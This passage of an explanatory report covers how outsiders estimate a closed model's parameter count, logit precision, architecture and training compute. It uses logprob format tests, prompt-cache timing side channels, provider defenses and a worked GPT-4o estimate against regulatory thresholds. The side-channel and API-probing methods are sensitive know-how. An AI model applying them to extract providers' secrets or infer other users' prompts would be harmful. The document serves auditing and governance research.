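The logprobs don't look like multiples of 0.25, but adding 2.827 to all three turns them back into multiples. If C's logit had been 0.6, no single number would have worked for all three tokens.

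Real formats have unevenly spaced values, but the test is similar. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 65,536 values. The program tries each of them as the first token's logit. Each try gives a candidate for the number to add, and the program checks whether adding it also turns the other 19 logprobs into valid BF16 values. It tests 8-bit formats first, then finer ones. If none fits, it classifies the logits as FP32, a 32-bit format.

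Zhang and colleagues found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's logits were classified as BF16 on 97 of 100 prompts. A BF16 result is stronger evidence than an FP32 result, because 20 logprobs are very unlikely to match BF16 by coincidence, while logits are classified as FP32 whenever no other format fits. Logits in a nonstandard format would also be classified as FP32, as would BF16 logits that a provider had adjusted with 32-bit arithmetic.

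BF16 may also explain why OpenAI's API appeared to round unlikely tokens' logprobs to the nearest eighth. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can store only multiples of an eighth, so the rounding may have been a side effect of the format rather than a defense by OpenAI.

The number format of a model's logits is little help in estimating the model's size. A provider can store the weights at 8 or 4 bits and still calculate the logits in BF16, so someone estimating size from speed can't infer the weights' precision from the logits' format. The format is more useful for tracking changes. If a model's logits switched from FP32 to BF16, the provider probably changed either the model or the software that runs it.

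### Architecture from cached prompts

Response times can also reveal how attention works in a model. Many providers keep a prompt's KV cache for a while after processing it. If another prompt starts with the same text, the model can reuse the cache and answer sooner.

A model can reuse the data it computed for the beginning of an earlier prompt only if a new ending leaves that data unchanged. This is true of a decoder, the design behind virtually all chat models, because each token takes information only from earlier tokens. In an encoder, every token also takes information from later ones, so a new ending changes all the data. If a model responds faster when a prompt has a familiar beginning and a new ending, it is therefore a decoder.

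Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this to study text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors for uses such as search. Embedding models can be either encoders or decoders, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed which this one was. The test had four steps:

1. Send a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, so that the provider is likely to cache it.
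2. Send a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and time the response.
3. Time the response to a completely new random prompt of the same length.
4. Collect 250 timings of each kind and check whether the first kind tends to be faster, requiring odds of less than one in 100 million that chance explains the difference.

Responses were faster when a prompt began the same way as an earlier one, so the model is a decoder, assuming it is a Transformer. Gu and colleagues also checked that changing the ending changed the vector, which ruled out OpenAI simply returning a stored answer. When they repeated a prompt exactly, the numbers in the faster responses differed by about one part in 10,000 or less. The researchers suggest that OpenAI stores cached data at lower precision, but they couldn't confirm it.

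The test's positive results are reliable, but it can miss caching. It found caching at 8 of 17 providers in September and October 2024. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, it found that users shared a cache only within their own organization, which matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. But it missed DeepSeek's caching, even though DeepSeek's responses showed cache hits. A model that shows no speedup could therefore still be a decoder.

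For chat models, each test cost between $1.69 and $8.44. The test distinguishes only between two broad designs. Gu and colleagues also tried Llama models of several sizes and found no clear relationship between size and how easy it was to detect caching.

Caching can also spoil other timing methods. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model took 22 percent as long to produce its first token for a cached prompt as for a new one. Applying NightVision's timing formula to such responses would give less than a quarter of the true depth. Starting every prompt with fresh random text avoids this.

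### Defenses and their costs

Providers can disguise response times, but this makes their service slower. To hide caching from timing tests, they could delay answers to cached prompts until they take as long as new ones. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save computing power, but users would lose the speed. Hiding depth would slow the service more, because answers to short prompts would have to take as long as answers to long ones. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) also considers sending each answer all at once instead of token by token. Users would then see nothing until the answer was finished, and tests that request only one token would be unaffected.

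Random delays slow responses for users and give little protection. If a provider added between zero and two seconds to each response, users would wait an extra second on average. An outsider who averaged 100 timings, the number Ellis and colleagues took at each prompt length, would reduce the random error to about 0.06 seconds. More than half of the APIs that Gu and colleagues tested also reported the server's processing time, often in undocumented fields. Removing those fields would make timing less precise, with almost no effect on most users.

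Giving each customer a separate cache protects privacy, because nobody can use timing to guess what other people have asked. *Governing the KV Cache* estimates from simulations that separating caches selectively would keep 93 percent of caching's benefit. Neither approach hides the architecture, because an outsider can still test the cache with their own prompts. Hiding it would require disguising the speedup or turning caching off.

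Adding slight random noise to the logprobs is enough to hide the number format and would hardly matter to most users. Hiding the model's width is harder because NightVision draws many tokens repeatedly, so an outsider could average out noise that changed with each request. Limiting the number of requests would be more effective, since the method needs five billion of them, and few honest customers would notice the limit. NightVision would also be easy to spot because it sends the same five random characters a million times, which few customers have a reason to do.

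Removing logprobs stops both methods completely, but people also use logprobs for other purposes. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that a program for classifying text with Gemini 3 models had suddenly stopped working because it requested the top five logprobs. Logprobs also let customers check cheaply that a provider hasn't silently changed a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that requests a single token at a time and compares the token's average logprob over many requests. Without logprobs, customers have to look for changes in the output text, which takes many more queries.

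## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Published figures for GPT-4o's size run from a lower bound of 111 billion parameters to 1.8 trillion. Exploding Topics, a website about trends, traces the highest to CNET. It rests on a remark by OpenAI's technology chief that GPT-4o "brings GPT-4-level intelligence to everything", which is poor evidence, since a smaller model can match an older one. Most of the other figures come from methods whose errors outsiders have measured, so it is possible to combine them. The procedure has seven steps:

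1. Name the exact quantity, including the version of the model and whether the figure means total or active parameters. For compute, state which stages of training it covers.
2. List every published figure and trace it to its origin.
3. Turn each figure into a bound or a range with a stated probability.
4. Merge figures that share a source, and treat methods that tend to err together as one.
5. Average the logarithms, with more weight on the narrower ranges.
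6. Check whether the size, the compute and the amount of training data can all be right.
7. Publish the assumptions along with the result.

Epoch AI has combined evidence in this way for a few models. Its figure for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, combines an estimate from hardware with one from benchmark scores. For Mistral Large 2, it used benchmark scores, details of the training cluster and what it knew about the previous Mistral Large. GPT-4o is a better worked example because nearly every method applies to it.

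### Sorting the figures for GPT-4o

This section estimates the total parameter count of GPT-4o as OpenAI sold it in 2024. OpenAI released several versions under that name. Epoch AI's estimate from price and speed used the November 2024 version, while the memorization tests date from 2026 and may have queried a different one. The calculation assumes all the versions are the same size.

Four of the published figures are about 200 billion. Epoch AI derived one from price and speed, and The Decoder repeated it. The figure in Microsoft's MEDEC paper comes from a supposition on Thompson's website. Exploding Topics cites the *Times of India* for "over 200 billion" without giving a reason. Only Epoch AI's figure has a calculation that others can check, so the four count as one estimate.

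| Evidence | Figure | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Price and speed | 200 billion total | A range |
| MEDEC, *Times of India*, The Decoder | 200 billion | None |
| Recall of obscure facts | 390 billion total | A range |
| Completing famous passages | 139 billion; at least 111 billion | A range, after a correction; a lower bound |
| Input price of $2.50 per million tokens | At most 1.8 trillion active | None, because it excludes so little |
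| Benchmark scores | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A check on the size |

### Turning the figures into ranges

Epoch AI allows for a factor of two error in its estimate of 200 billion parameters, which is vaguer than giving a 90 percent interval. If errors larger than twofold happen about one time in three, the 90 percent interval extends a factor of three either way, from 67 to 600 billion.

Erdil's later model of serving costs supports a range that wide. It predicts that a model shaped like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total parameters, could have matched GPT-4o's speed and given OpenAI a ninefold markup. That seems high, but price and speed don't rule it out.

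GPT-4o's score of 65.4 on Li's revised test of factual recall corresponds to 390 billion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 122 billion to 1.25 trillion. Guessing probably didn't inflate this estimate, because in the fifth of the test's seven tiers GPT-4o scored 56 percent and answered only 2 percent of the questions wrong. That means it declined to answer most of the rest, so it may know more than its score indicates.

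Nikolić's estimate of 139 billion parameters needs correcting if GPT-4o is a mixture of experts, because his estimates for such models were typically 43 percent of the true size. Dividing by 0.43 gives 323 billion.

The correction is crude, but it would have put 14 of his 16 mixture-of-experts models within a factor of 1.6 of their true sizes. The other two estimates would have been 2.2 times too small for MiMo-V2-Pro and four times too large for WizardLM-2. This test slightly overstates the correction's accuracy, because the 43 percent comes from the same 16 models.

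Both memorization tests depend on what a developer trained its model to remember and to say, so they could easily both be wrong about the same model. Twelve open-weight mixture-of-experts models appear in both papers, so the two tests' errors can be compared. The table shows the six largest, with sizes in billions of parameters. The last column is the geometric mean of the two estimates, the number whose logarithm is the average of their logarithms.

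| Model | True size | Factual recall | Passages, corrected | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,550 | 1,470 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 296 | 460 | 369 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 1,300 | 1,030 | 1,160 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670 | 152 | 1,010 | 392 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 333 | 274 | 302 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 | 356 | 363 | 359 |

For 11 of the 12 models, the two tests erred in the same direction, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Averaging them removes less error than it would if their errors were independent. The average was within a factor of two of the true value for ten models and off by a factor of 2.7 at worst.

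Three of the 12 true sizes fell outside Li's 90 percent interval, when about one would be expected. Two of the three are MiMo-V2-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, for which his results list no size. He also left some models out of the fit because they refused unusually often or because later training had damaged their recall. Nobody can tell in advance whether a closed model has either problem, so his interval is probably too narrow for closed models.

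For GPT-4o, the geometric mean of 390 billion and 323 billion is 355 billion. A factor-of-three margin either way is slightly wider than the largest error in the 12 cases.

### The combined size

That leaves two estimates, 200 billion from price and speed and 355 billion from memorization. To combine estimates on a logarithmic scale, weight each one's logarithm by 1/(ln *f*)², where *f* is the factor by which its 90 percent range extends either way. Here *f* is 3 for both, so the weights are equal and the result is

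√(200 × 355) = 266 billion parameters

If the errors are independent, the new factor is 3 to the power 1/√2, or about 2.2. The 90 percent range is therefore about 120 to 580 billion. Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion is just below that range, so it does not change the range.

Counting all four figures of 200 billion separately would have given an estimate of 224 billion, with a range of only 137 to 366 billion. The estimate would hardly have changed, but three numbers with no evidence behind them would have made it look far more certain.

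Memorization raised the estimate from Epoch AI's 200 billion, while price and speed kept it well below 355 billion. No other choice has as large an effect. If GPT-4o is dense, the correction for mixtures of experts doesn't apply and the estimate falls to 216 billion. The first version of the factual test gave 720 billion, an error that nearly doubled that input, but using it would raise the combined estimate by only a sixth, to 310 billion. Li suggested that adding evidence from prices and speeds could narrow his interval, and it does, from a factor of 3.2 to 2.2, provided that the two kinds of evidence don't share an error.

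### Whether the size fits the compute

For each possible design, dividing the benchmark estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by six times the number of active parameters gives the number of training tokens needed.

| Active parameters | Design | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison | 15.6 trillion |
| 200 billion | Dense, as Thompson supposed | 32 trillion |
| 100 billion | 38 percent of 266 billion | 63 trillion |
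| 41 billion | GPT-4's reported active share of 266 billion | 154 trillion |
| 15 billion | DeepSeek-V3's active share of 266 billion | 430 trillion |

Epoch AI calculated Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, also 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from its known parameter count and amount of training data. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak, and the largest count in the European Commission's examples is 36 trillion. GPT-4o also handles images and sound, which would add tokens, but 154 trillion is hard to believe for a model from 2024. If GPT-4o is a mixture of experts with GPT-4's proportions, either the compute estimate is too high or the active parameter count is too low.

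One way to settle a conflict like this is to adjust every input toward agreement, moving the least certain ones the most. Suppose the starting values are 41 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which imply 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The benchmark estimate is 7.7 times higher.

The next step is to decide how wrong each number could be. For the active parameter count, a reasonable 90 percent range is a factor of five in either direction, since the count could be anywhere from 15 billion to the whole model. Epoch AI's own test of the benchmark method suggests a factor of five for compute as well. For the tokens, a factor of 2.5 gives a range of 8 to 50 trillion.

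The squared logarithms of these factors are 2.6, 2.6 and 0.84, so changes to the active count and the compute should each close 43 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and a change to the token count should close the other 14 percent. The first two therefore change by a factor of 7.7^0.43 = 2.4 and the third by a factor of 7.7^0.14 = 1.3. The active count rises to about 100 billion and the token count to 27 trillion, while the compute falls to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

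An active count of 100 billion parameters is compatible with GPT-4o's speed. Erdil's model gives 107 tokens per second for a dense model with 70 billion parameters, before any gain from speculative decoding, and GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second. An active count of 100 billion would mean either that GPT-4o uses a much larger share of its parameters for each token than DeepSeek's models do, or that its total parameter count is near the top of the range.

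The lower compute figure is plausible too. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, which would make the benchmark estimate too high.

The result depends on the assumed number of training tokens, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Assuming 40 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would put the compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Publishing the result

The finished estimate for GPT-4o looks like this:

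| Quantity | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 266 billion | 120 to 580 billion |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 30 to 330 billion |
| Training tokens | 27 trillion | 11 to 62 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Such a table should also state that all versions of GPT-4o are assumed to be the same size, that the correction for mixtures of experts may not apply, and that the range for training tokens is a judgment. The compute estimate covers GPT-4o's own training but not the compute used to generate any training text with a larger model. Listing the inputs and error factors lets a reader who disagrees with one change it and redo the arithmetic. If only "266 billion" were published, it would soon be repeated without its assumptions, as "200 billion" was.

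The publisher should also give the date and say which figures were discarded and why. Otherwise someone may come across the discarded figures in the MEDEC paper and cite them as confirmation of the estimate.

### Checking estimates against later disclosures

Developers seldom release the weights of a model they once kept closed, so outsiders get few chances to check their estimates. Grok-2 is an exception. Epoch AI had estimated its training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk, and had labeled the figure "High-precision". xAI published the weights in August 2025, and the accompanying configuration implies about 270 billion total parameters, of which about 115 billion are active.

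Grok-2's weights give its size but not the number of tokens it was trained on, so they can test the compute estimate but not confirm it. At 115 billion active parameters, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP requires 43 trillion training tokens, nearly three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B had. That's possible, particularly if xAI repeated some of its data, but it is a lot for a model released in August 2024. With Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, Grok-2 would have taken only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate now looks more likely to be too high than too low.

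Grok-2, released three months after GPT-4o, uses 43 percent of its parameters for each token, so the 38 percent share estimated for GPT-4o would not have been strange in 2024.

Mistral Large 2 shows the same limit. Anyone can download it and count its 123 billion parameters, all of them active, but Epoch AI still had to estimate its training compute. The estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies 28 trillion training tokens, which can't be checked from the weights.

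Size estimates are easier to check. Gao used test scores to match OpenAI's models to sizes, and three years later OpenAI confirmed the widths of two of them, ada and babbage, which supported his matches. Ranges are better to check than single numbers, because over many models about nine in ten of the 90 percent ranges should contain the true value. If only six in ten do, the ranges are too narrow, even if the central estimates are good.

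Some predictions still cannot be scored. In December 2024, Epoch AI gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, which it expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 supports this prediction, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed nothing that would settle whether it holds for their models.

### When a rough estimate is enough

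Whether a wide range matters depends on the question. If the question is only whether a model exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate's distance from the threshold matters as much as its error. The table gives the probability that a model's true compute is above the threshold for each of the three error ranges in Epoch AI's confidence grades, assuming that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

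| Estimate (FLOP) | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 10²⁶ | Over 99% | 95% | 86% |

Grok-3's training compute is estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would still be far over the threshold even if that estimate were ten times too high, so there is no need to refine the estimate if the threshold is the only concern. But for a model estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even a good estimate leaves a 15 percent chance that the true figure is under the threshold.

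GPT-4o is one of the unclear cases. The benchmark estimate alone gives it about a 91 percent chance of exceeding the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the check against training data lowers this to about 73 percent. After the same check, GPT-4o has less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 73 percent figure should probably be higher, because the European Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a larger model generated much of GPT-4o's training text, that compute alone could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

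In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Twenty-five of the 33 have a compute figure. For 13 of those, the figure is under 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if it were a threefold overestimate, the model would actually be below the threshold. Epoch AI rated five of the 13 "High-precision", mostly because it knew their size and data, so only the other eight are in real doubt.

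One of the eight is Inflection-2.5, which is on the list only because Epoch AI assumed it took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. The developer's comparison with GPT-4 would put it at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

For the eight models without a compute figure, Epoch AI relied on comparisons. Meta had reported slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP for its video generator, Movie Gen. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 did better with users, and both companies had more computing power than Meta, so Epoch AI put the two models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It similarly ruled out image generators because Stable Diffusion 3 had taken less than 10²³ FLOP and some of the best newer ones came from companies too small for a training run a hundred times that size. Such comparisons can be enough to judge whether a model passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but not to estimate how much compute it took.

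The count of 33 leaves out about a year and a half of releases, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one. If the middle figure is right, nearly as many models now exceed ten times the European threshold as Epoch AI could find above the threshold itself in mid-2025. A rough estimate is therefore enough to tell whether most leading models exceed the European threshold, and the difficult cases are increasingly smaller models and those near California's threshold.

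Any such count also depends on the definition of a single model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it lists DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as a single entry. A regulator that treated every released version as a separate model would get a longer list from the same compute estimates.
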